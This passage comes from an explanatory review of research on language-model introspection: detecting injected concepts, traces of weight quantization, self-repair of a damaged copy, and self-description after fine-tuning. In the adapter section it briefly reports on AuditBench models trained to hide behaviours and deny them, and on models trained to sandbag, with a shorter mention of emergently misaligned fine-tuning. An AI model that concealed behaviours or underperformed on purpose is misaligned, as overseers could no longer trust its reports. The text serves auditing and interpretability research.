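When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply, the model became more likely to accept the word as its own. It sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, as if it were checking the word against what it had been about to say.

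A check of this kind might help detect faults in the step that picks the next token, such as the 2025 bug that sometimes made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token. The resulting token would conflict with the preceding activations, though usually much less than in the experiment, because the next most probable token is often reasonable too. The check would do little to detect damaged weights, because they would affect both the model's expectation and the token it produces.

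### How an injected concept leads to a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) investigates how Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, detects concepts injected into its activations. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37, and the model detected about 39 percent of them. To trace what happened after the injection, they used a transcoder, which approximates part of a layer's computation as a large set of separate features, each active for particular kinds of content.

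They found two groups of features. The first, which they call evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to disturbances in certain directions. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others normally respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing.

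The second group, the gates, lies in layers 45 to 61. Gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they push the model towards answering "no". If the evidence carriers suppress the gates strongly enough, the model can answer "yes".

To test whether the gates cause the answer, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but held the gates at the levels they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they instead set the gates to their suppressed levels without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. The gates therefore account for only part of the effect. When the researchers disabled the evidence carriers during an injection, the most important gate became about twice as active, as the account predicts.

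When Macar and colleagues took pairs of well-detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, the model reported an injection in both directions for 23.3 percent of the pairs. A much simpler explanation of the model's reports, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes", doesn't account for these pairs, because reversing such a vector should push the model towards "no". Something in the network responds to the size of a disturbance as well as its direction.

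Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, but how easily the model can put a concept into words still seems to be related to whether it detects the concept. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each vector promoted the concept's own word as the next token. Vectors that promoted it more strongly tended to lie closer to the detected end of the line between the average detected and the average missed concept (a correlation of 0.605).

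### How training produces the ability and the denials

A base model is a language model that has had only its first training, on a huge body of text. It can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. The base version of Gemma3-27B could not tell trials with an injected thought from trials without one, reporting an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42.3 percent of trials without.

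Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-3.1-32B, released by its developers from each stage of training, to find out when the ability appears. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The ability first appeared after DPO. The researchers then ran their own versions of the training, starting from the fine-tuned copy, to find out which part was responsible.

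| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, as released | −11.5 |
| DPO, as released | +9.8 |
| DPO, repeated by the researchers | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model seems to learn to detect injections because its training compares better replies with worse ones. The subject of the replies matters less, since training on any one of the data set's subject areas produced some ability. The developers evidently did not intend to teach the model to detect injections, and Macar and colleagues don't know why this training has that effect.

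Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts or inner states. Earlier research found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma3-27B, detection of weaker injections (strength 2) rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent.

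These figures show how little a denial from the ordinary model means. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials. The model says "no" in 89.2 percent of trials with an injection and in every trial without one, so after a "no" the chance that there was an injection is

89.2 / (89.2 + 100) = 47 percent.

Before the model answered, the chance that its activations had been disturbed was 50 percent. With the refusal direction removed, a "no" lowers that chance to 28 percent, and a "yes" raises it to 90 percent. A "yes" from the ordinary model is still more reliable, because that model gave no false alarms.

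### Signals that fade before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model's answer also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it had detected anything. The model could answer correctly only by using activations stored from the first exchange. The researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from the model instead of sampling replies, which let them measure very small changes.

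With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 percent. With an added document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier activations and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The probability of "yes" differed most between trials with and without an injection around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where it approached 100 percent after an injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two much larger models. In trials where these models answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of the probability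 of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

A model can therefore say that it noticed nothing while its activations contain a clear trace of the injection, and that trace may already favour the right answer. The gates that Macar and colleagues describe are one possible reason for this denial, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether Qwen has them.

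Part of the middle-layer signal may arise because injection makes Qwen's answers less stable in general. Injection hardly changed its answers to questions with obvious answers, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection. Prompts that help one model can also harm another. The document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

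### Training models to detect injections

Developers can also train a model to report injections. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma3-27B's activations at all times. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in training, without adding false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report signals that were already there, because such a small change was enough.

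In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models more extensively, on 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

These models detect only a narrow range of disturbances. Their training examples included random vectors, which they learned not to report as concepts. When Rivera and Africa made concept vectors by other methods, one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, detected them only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. It reported 91 percent of the vectors from one method, which were closely aligned with the training vectors, but only 1 percent of those from another method, which were not.

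Being able to report an injection did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. Gemma 2 9B gave that answer 14.1 percent of the time on average before it was trained to report injections, and 39.6 percent afterwards. The other four models in this test also became easier to mislead. One reason is that strong injections often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

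### Detecting that something is wrong but not what

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models can detect injections but argue that detection carries no information about the injected concept. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama detected 31.7 percent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 percent of trials at any layer.

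The wrong guesses suggest that the models lacked even partial access to the injected concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. With partial access, the wrong guesses would probably be related to the concept, such as "violin" after an injection of "trumpets". Instead, the models guessed common, concrete and pleasant words.

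Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at the middle and later layers. They conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection may then push the right word into its reply.

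Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that more information survives. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts, removed it, and asked the model to identify the concept by its number in a shuffled list, so merely making the injected word more likely could not produce the right answer. Under the best prompt, the choices read from a layer near the end of the model carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3.17 (perfect identification). The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

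Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their results, identification was best under a prompt that left detection no better than chance, so the information was available to a researcher even when the model failed to report an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions weaken the claim that models detect injections at all. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it reported injections in itself more often, injection made it claim to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time. It also said "yes" in 16.3 percent of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those settings it said "yes"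 more often when asked about an injection in itself, so the researchers still believe the effect is genuine, but part of the measured detection is probably a tendency to agree to strange suggestions.

A signal that something is wrong, even one that doesn't identify the problem, could still help a degraded model, which might only need a prompt to be more careful. The model could not use that signal alone to determine whether it had lost its ability to do arithmetic or to use French.

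### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise two objections to research on introspection in language models. One concerns experiments in which a model predicts facts about its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only the input words, before any layer had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model, so the model could have learned the pattern from the sentences without using any information about its activations.

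They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact when a text contradicted it. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", made these predictions at least as well as the models did. Models in Ackerman's game also relied on surface cues.

Their other objection is that every trial in Lindsey's concept injection design either has an injection or is completely normal, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would do just as well as one that could tell that its activations had changed. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

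Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both told injections from normal trials, much as Claude had, but they also labelled many trials with a strange prompt as injections. Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed close to chance, mostly choosing "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's test is not enough to show introspection. They do not conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell injections from manipulated text.

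In an earlier, related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into a model's activations while it read a sentence about something else, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the injected concept was not simply replacing the text. However, each question told the model which of the two to report, so it never had to work out for itself where an unusual signal came from.

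A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports the critics. In some prompts they falsely told Qwen that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept, when they had injected the concept into its activations. Given the document about introspection, Qwen correctly reported whether there had been an intervention 84 percent of the time under this false description and 70 percent under the true one. It would thus agree that its weights had changed when they had not. The researchers claim only that the model can report an intervention, and say they have not tested whether it can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

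Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model represents its own states as its own. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and would often be right without monitoring anything in a richer sense. Awareness of loss does not require this richer monitoring. Their finding about prompts matters more for degradation, because a system that can't tell a fault in itself from a strange request can't recognise the fault as its own.

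### From an injected concept to a lost ability

An injected concept is probably easier to detect than a lost ability. Lindsey's injections began partway through a conversation, after the model had processed the instructions normally, so its earlier activations could serve as a baseline. Damage to the weights, such as from compression, affects every token, so the model has no undamaged stretch of the conversation for comparison.

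An injected concept is a large, meaningful disturbance in a single direction, whereas the rounding errors from compression are small changes spread through the whole network and may resemble random noise more closely. Models are poor at reporting random noise. Claude Opus 4.1 reported few of the random vectors Lindsey injected, and in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, noise of the same size as a concept vector hardly changed Qwen's answers.

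Rivera and Africa's analysis of when a detector can work helps explain why. If an injection adds αv to the activations, the best simple detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where Σ describes how activations ordinarily vary from one prompt to another. A disturbance stands out if it is large, or if it points in a direction in which the activations seldom vary. The detector also has to know the direction v in advance. Compression would disturb the activations in different directions on different inputs, so a detector tuned to one direction would miss much of it.

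Very strong injections cause something like functional degradation, and self-reports get worse when this happens. Lindsey describes models that stopped answering the question and wrote only about the injected concept, or produced garbled text. With "vegetables" injected, one model replied that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". He counts such replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent replies when they calculate detection rates, so their rates omit the trials in which the model was most impaired.

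Damage to a model could also impair the circuit that detects an injection. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, the layers that contain the evidence carriers and gates had intact weights, but compression usually changes the weights of all layers.

A model can also keep this circuit while losing another ability. As a side effect, Rivera and Africa's training lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, although the trained model detected 95 percent of injected concepts. Its training on injected vectors had not taught it to report the loss of its mathematical ability.

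## Language models reporting lasting changes to their weights

Unlike injecting a concept, compressing a model changes it permanently. Izawa and colleagues tested whether language models can detect that their own weights are compressed. They asked the models directly, searched the activations for signs of compression, and then tried to train the models to report it.

### Asking compressed models about themselves

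The four models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, where the last number gives the weights in billions. Each came in its original 16-bit form and in copies with 8 and 4 bits per weight. The researchers made the copies by plain rounding, known as round-to-nearest, and by two more careful methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors from those already rounded. AWQ limits the rounding error in the weights that matter most on sample text. All three methods divide the weights into small groups, usually of 128, and give each group its own grid of allowed values.

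Each model had to say whether anyone had modified its internals, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. The researchers varied the framing, the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options to produce 240 versions of each question, and each model answered every version three times. In one condition, the model had only the question, so any clue had to come from its activations. In the other, the conversation began with a test question and the model's own answer to it. This idea came from the video replays that help some stroke patients.

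At 8 bits, the models' answers hardly differed from those of the 16-bit originals, so they carried almost no information about the compression. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, while Llama and Qwen3-32B changed little, and the results varied by nearly 20 percentage points between compression methods. Giving the models their own text did not consistently help.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes at 4 bits to severe degradation disturbing a model's answers generally, rather than to awareness. The variation between methods doesn't prove this, because some methods did more damage than others, so accurate reports of damage would vary too. Comparing the models is more informative. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B lost an average of only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, yet its reports of quantization rose. Qwen3-32B lost 15.7 points, and its reports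 stayed about the same.

### A trace without a readout

To find out whether the models contained any information to report, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They gave the same 3,000 prompts to the 16-bit version of each model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, then used a probe to identify which version had produced the activations. Random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

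Before the first compressed layer, where the three versions are still identical, the probe did no better than guessing. Immediately after that layer, it was right almost every time when it used the activations on the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy stayed near 100 percent through the middle layers and above 80 percent to the end. Using only the direction of the activations worked as well as using the full activations, while using only their overall size gave an accuracy of about 60 percent at best.

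The linear probe's success means that part of the shift rounding errors cause in the activations is the same from one prompt to the next. If the errors had pushed the activations in a different direction for every prompt, the probe would have failed. However, each compressed copy is a fixed file with fixed rounding errors, and the probe had labelled examples from all three files. It may have learned to recognise those files without being able to tell whether a new one contains rounding errors.

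The models' answers contained almost no trace of which version had written them. The 16-bit model read answers from all three versions, and a probe classified each answer by version using that model's activations. Accuracy stayed just below 40 percent. For Gemma, the probe correctly identified 47.6 percent of the 4-bit answers, 36.7 percent of the 16-bit ones and 29.8 percent of the 8-bit ones.

This may be partly because these copies had lost very little ability. At 4 bits, the GPTQ copies scored 0.3 to 4.3 points below the originals on MMLU-Pro, and a model that answers nearly as well as before will probably write much the same text.

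The activations therefore contain a clear trace of compression, but the models lack a mechanism connecting that trace to their reports. Ordinary training does little to encourage one, because it doesn't include labeled examples of a model's own activations at different bit-widths.

### Learning to recognise compressed text

Izawa and colleagues next trained the 16-bit models to recognise text from compressed versions. In one task, the model had to name the bit-width of the version that generated a single text. In the others, it had to pick which of two or three texts from different versions was generated at a given bit-width.

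The raw scores aren't comparable, because guessing works better with two options than with three. The researchers therefore rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 60 percent with three options becomes (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40, and 61 percent with two options becomes (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.22. The raw scores are almost the same, but the first corrected score is nearly twice the second.

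| Task | Chance | Before training, four models | After training | Corrected, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the bit-width of one text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% | 0.03–0.09 |
| Choose between two texts | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Choose among three texts | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% | 0.42–0.44 |

With three texts, the models picked out the 4-bit text more than 85 percent of the time but were right about the other two less than half the time. A judge that always found the 4-bit text and guessed between the other two would score 67 percent on average, so the models' overall score of 61 to 63 percent doesn't require any ability to tell 8-bit from 16-bit text.

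A model in use normally has only its latest answer to judge from, and the models could barely do the task that way. If someone saved answers from before the compression and put them in its context, the model could do the easier task of comparing its latest answer with the old ones.

The experiment may overestimate how well a damaged model would do, because the judge was always the intact 16-bit version. It may also underestimate how visible damage can be. Before training, the researchers discarded refusals, failed answers and answers that had collapsed into repetition, so the most obvious symptoms were missing from the test.

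### Training a readout

The last experiment used an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The common type is called LoRA. For a weight matrix W, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter for W has only about 131,000 weights, and training changes only those.

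Izawa and colleagues attached the same adapter to the 16-bit version of a model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, and trained the adapter to make each version state its own bit-width. All three versions received identical text, so the adapter could produce different answers only by using differences between the versions. Accuracy passed 90 percent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 percent, even on questions with wording not used in training. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies labelled as 16, 8 and 4 bits, accuracy never rose above chance.

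The trace is therefore usable, but the adapter learned something very narrow. It failed on copies made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, and it labelled every 8-bit copy "16-bit". Accuracy also fell steeply for GPTQ copies when only the number of weights in a group changed. An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ copies showed the same weakness.

The models also learned to name their bit-width without learning what it implied. After training, they named it much more accurately in the original tests, with Qwen3-8B exceeding 80 percent. But on related questions, they became more likely to say that they were quantized or abnormal at every bit-width, including 16. The training also made their answers to general questions too short and slightly lowered their benchmark scores.

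Izawa and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that quantization leaves no universal trace. An adapter that has to distinguish three files, or five with the AWQ copies, can succeed by memorising what is peculiar to each, so it does not need to learn what compressed models have in common. Training on dozens of compression methods would better test whether there is anything common to learn.

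### Why bit-width is a poor measure of loss

The changes in MMLU-Pro scores after compression show that a model's bit-width is only loosely related to its abilities. The GPTQ figures are for groups of 128 weights.

| Compression | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 61.6 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
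| AWQ, 8-bit | +0.3 | +0.1 | −18.8 | −0.1 |
| Round-to-nearest, 8-bit | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −4.3 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.5 | −4.1 | −25.5 | −2.5 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | −2.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −43.3 |

Apart from Gemma with AWQ, no 8-bit copy in the table lost more than half a point. A model that accurately monitored its own abilities would have nothing to report in those cases, so the similar answers from 8-bit models and their originals are not evidence that the 8-bit models would miss a real loss.

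Bit-width can be a misleading guide to degradation. Gemma's 8-bit AWQ copy lost 18.8 points, while its 4-bit GPTQ copy lost 2.8. Someone who knew only the bit-widths would expect the 4-bit copy to be more degraded. Asking a model for its bit-width is a little like asking stroke patients which artery is blocked, which few could say even if they know that their arm is weak.

The measured loss also depends on the test. Round-to-nearest quantization at 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 43.3 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 3.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The scores alone don't show why, but the damage may have mostly affected how the model gave its answers on MMLU-Pro, as in Wang and Bagci's experiment, where many badly formatted replies still contained the correct answer.

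All four models are small or medium-sized and had to answer without reasoning first. A model allowed to reason might try a few sums, check them, and find evidence of a problem that it could not detect from its activations. Izawa and colleagues mention reasoning as a promising extension and say that degradation may look different in larger models.

There is some evidence that compression damage affects the output of larger models more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compressed only certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier in the text. It measured how much of the resulting loss reached the model's output, since other parts of a network can make up for some of it. In both model families tested, more of the loss reached the output in larger models. If this also holds for compressing a whole model, larger models will have more damage to notice, though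 they may be no better at noticing it.

### Comparing the model with a stored reference

Izawa and colleagues propose that a model could memorise what its activations look like when it is uncompressed, then report any departure from them. The model would then not need to learn a separate label for every compression method. They also suggest training models to reason about the trace before answering.

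In a simple version of the first idea, developers would run the intact model on a fixed prompt and store its activations, μ. Later, they would run the model on the same prompt and record the new activations, h. An alarm would go off if the distance ‖h − μ‖ exceeded the small variation that occurs in the intact model. Because the prompt never changes, even slight damage might be detectable, whichever direction it shifts the activations.

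This method detects change whether or not the model has lost any ability. It would flag a harmless 8-bit copy or an update that improved the model. Wang and Bagci's observers also had stored results from the intact model, but they still couldn't estimate how much ability the damaged one had lost. Developers would have to work out, for each model, which changes come with lower scores.

They would also have to decide where to keep the reference. If the model memorises the reference in its weights, compression may distort it along with the activations. A separate program could store the reference safely and make the comparison. The program would then be doing the monitoring, but the model could still use the result if the program put it in the model's context.

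### A model that repaired a damaged copy of itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repair damage to its weights. In a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, they overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the normal spread of the weights in that matrix. Weaker noise, at 20 times the normal spread, had had little effect. The model solved 70.8 percent of a set of easy problems with that noise, compared with 69.8 percent before.

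The model could read and change the copy's weights with Python code, but it could not train the copy. It could run the copy up to 20 times, to test an edit on practice problems or to read the copy's activations. At the start, it received the copy's marked answers to 64 problems, all of which the copy had got wrong.

The repair went roughly as follows:

1. The model read the copy's activations, noticed that they grew enormously from layer to layer, and guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. Edits based on this guess failed.
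2. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median weight. In the damaged matrix the largest was 1,397 times the median, and in the others it was never more than about 162 times.
3. It limited every weight in that matrix, and in 19 others that it also suspected, to 15 times the median.
4. It tested the edited copy against the damaged one on the same problems, found an improvement, and submitted the edit.

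On 200 new mathematics problems, the original model solved 58.5 percent, the damaged copy none and the repaired copy 33.0 percent. The repair also raised accuracy on image problems from 7.3 to 70.2 percent. The model had identified the right matrix but overestimated how far the damage had spread. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the layer-30 matrix, the copy solved 55.0 percent. The repair replaced huge random values with small ones that did less harm, without recovering the original weights.

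The three smaller models in the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, did not raise their damaged copies' scores above zero. The 9-billion-weight model's code printed a figure showing that the damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model did not comment on it.

This is a good demonstration of diagnosis, but the model did not detect damage to itself. The model that did the repair ran on undamaged weights. It read in its prompt that some values were corrupted and that "the damage does not affect your own thinking", so it never had to notice a problem unprompted. Everything it learned about the copy came from marked answers, test runs and measurements, which another model or an engineer could also have used. The model was closer to a healthy doctor treating an identical twin than to a doctor who falls ill and treats themself, which is the comparison Fan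 and colleagues make.

The researchers had a good reason for this design, since a copy that solved no problems could hardly have written the code for its own repair. They suggest varying the strength of the damage in future work. With milder damage, the copy itself might be able to investigate without anyone telling it that something was wrong, which would test self-detection. Using damage that is harder to spot would also help, because each model had only one repair session, and ordinary compression doesn't produce weights over a thousand times the median.

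In other sessions the model edited its own undamaged weights. It read its marked answers and concluded that it was too verbose, because nearly all the answers it had finished were correct but many had run out of space. One of its edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, and an edit from a later series of sessions raised it by 6.6 points. The smallest model, given the same task, described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and changed nothing.

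In these sessions, the large model learned about its own shortcomings and acted on them. But the shortcomings were a fixed limit of an undamaged model, not a loss of ability. The model also got this information externally, even when it examined its own activations, because it read them as data through a tool. This resembles scientists studying scans of their own brains more than introspection.

### Models that can describe their acquired tendencies

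Models are better at reporting some lasting changes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions without training them to describe themselves. Lindsey recounts that these models answered "risk-seeking" when asked how they chose between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that another model from Betley and colleagues, fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

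For users, a model that has started writing insecure code has got worse. Its statement accurately warns them about the insecure code, but it describes only how the model behaves now, with no mention that its code used to be safer.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful in the harmful state than before it or after the reversal. Their ratings thus changed with their condition, as reports of a lost ability should. However, each model rated only its current state, and the researchers compared the ratings across time.

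A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changes the self-description and the behaviour together, without the model recognising anything. Training on risky choices may make ideas of risk more active on any subject, including when someone asks the model to describe itself. Lindsey imagines a similar case, in which a model says it is thinking about love because a researcher has made the word more likely. Results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They taught models to take risks by training a single vector added to the activations, and the models could still describe the tendency. Lindsey instead takes this result as evidence that these reports depend on a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts.

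*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that the smallest possible adapter, in which B has one column and A has one row, is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that one vector can reproduce the full effect on behaviour. The vectors differ between subject areas, so a system that relied on them would not have a general ability to notice changes in itself.

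The simple explanation accounts less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes of the options. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. A general inclination towards one idea wouldn't produce a set of roughly correct numbers.

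There is also evidence that models' self-descriptions can be out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their tendency to agree with what people tell them. The training made their predictions much more accurate, but it also changed the tendency. Gemma's tendency changed little, so its predictions remained nearly correct, while Llama's changed most, and its predictions partly described its behavior before the training. A compressed model could make the same mistake if its training had taught it how accurate it was before compression.

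Models can describe fine-tuned behaviour but not compression, possibly because language already has words for the behaviour. Fine-tuning on examples of risky choices pushes a model towards behaviour it can call "risky". The effects of rounding billions of weights have no such ready description, so a model would have to learn separately what they indicate.

### Adapters that put learned behaviour into words

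In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report such changes more reliably. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.3-70B to give each a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter that made every copy describe its own behaviour. Izawa and colleagues based their shared adapter on this method.

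The adapter also worked on models that differed from those it was trained on. AuditBench contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers trained them not to admit. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59 percent of cases with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool.

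Two of the other test models more closely resemble a model that has lost an ability. They had learned to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, they reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their replies, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that didn't sandbag. If a model is equally likely to belong to either group, one such reply raises the probability that it sandbags from 50 to 68 percent. This increase is a useful reason to investigate but a weak basis for a diagnosis, and the replies did not correctly identify which abilities the models were hiding. The models also still had those abilities, whereas a damaged model may have lost them.

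Variety in training made a large difference. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on one category of behaviour correctly described 20.5 percent of new behaviours from the training categories, while one trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9 to 10.0 percent and stopped improving after five categories. These results are another reason to doubt that an adapter trained on one or two compression methods can show what is possible, but they also suggest that more variety may not be enough.

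The adapter was better at reporting a behaviour that fine-tuning had added than one the original model already had. For two hidden behaviours, the reporting rates were 22 and 26 percent when the behaviour was new, but 8 and 10 percent when the adapter's training had started from a model that already had it. The adapter may use the original model as an implicit baseline and mainly detect departures from it, which would help in detecting a loss. But it often reports behaviours that don't exist, especially on the original model, and a degradation alarm with the same fault would often go off in healthy systems.

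Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has, since even very small adapters worked fairly well. They don't claim the resulting reports are introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

### Testing reports of a lost ability

A direct test of awareness of loss would have to compare a damaged model's reports about its abilities with its actual performance. Izawa and colleagues name layer removal as a next step beyond quantization. Wang and Bagci's damaged models would suit such a test because some are missing layers and researchers can recreate each copy exactly. Researchers could ask each copy to predict its scores on the 16 tasks, then check whether its predictions drop on the same tasks as its scores.

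But a correct prediction would not be enough, because abilities fail in nearly the same order under most kinds of damage. A model could predict that it had lost the ability to do long sums before the ability to name famous capitals without any information about itself. An intact model told only how badly another model was damaged could make the same prediction, so the damaged model's predictions would have to be more accurate than the intact model's.

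A more selective loss would make guessing harder. Researchers can ablate a model (switch off chosen parts of it) or train it further to unlearn a subject. Suppose one copy has lost only geography and another only arithmetic. If each copy predicted lower scores in the subject it had lost, before attempting any questions and without any hint in the prompt, the order in which abilities usually fail could not explain both predictions.

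## Machines built to find their own faults, and faults they miss

Ordinary language models have no part designed to monitor their abilities, but engineers have given other machines separate monitors, stored baselines and models of their own bodies. These additions let a machine detect losses it would otherwise miss, though each covers only certain faults.

### Units that test one another

The parts of a computer can test each other, but a faulty part may give wrong test results. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out how many parts a system needs to find the faulty ones anyway. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) still uses their model to study large multiprocessor systems.

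In the model, a healthy unit correctly reports whether the unit it tests is healthy or faulty. A faulty unit may report either result, regardless of the tested unit's actual condition.

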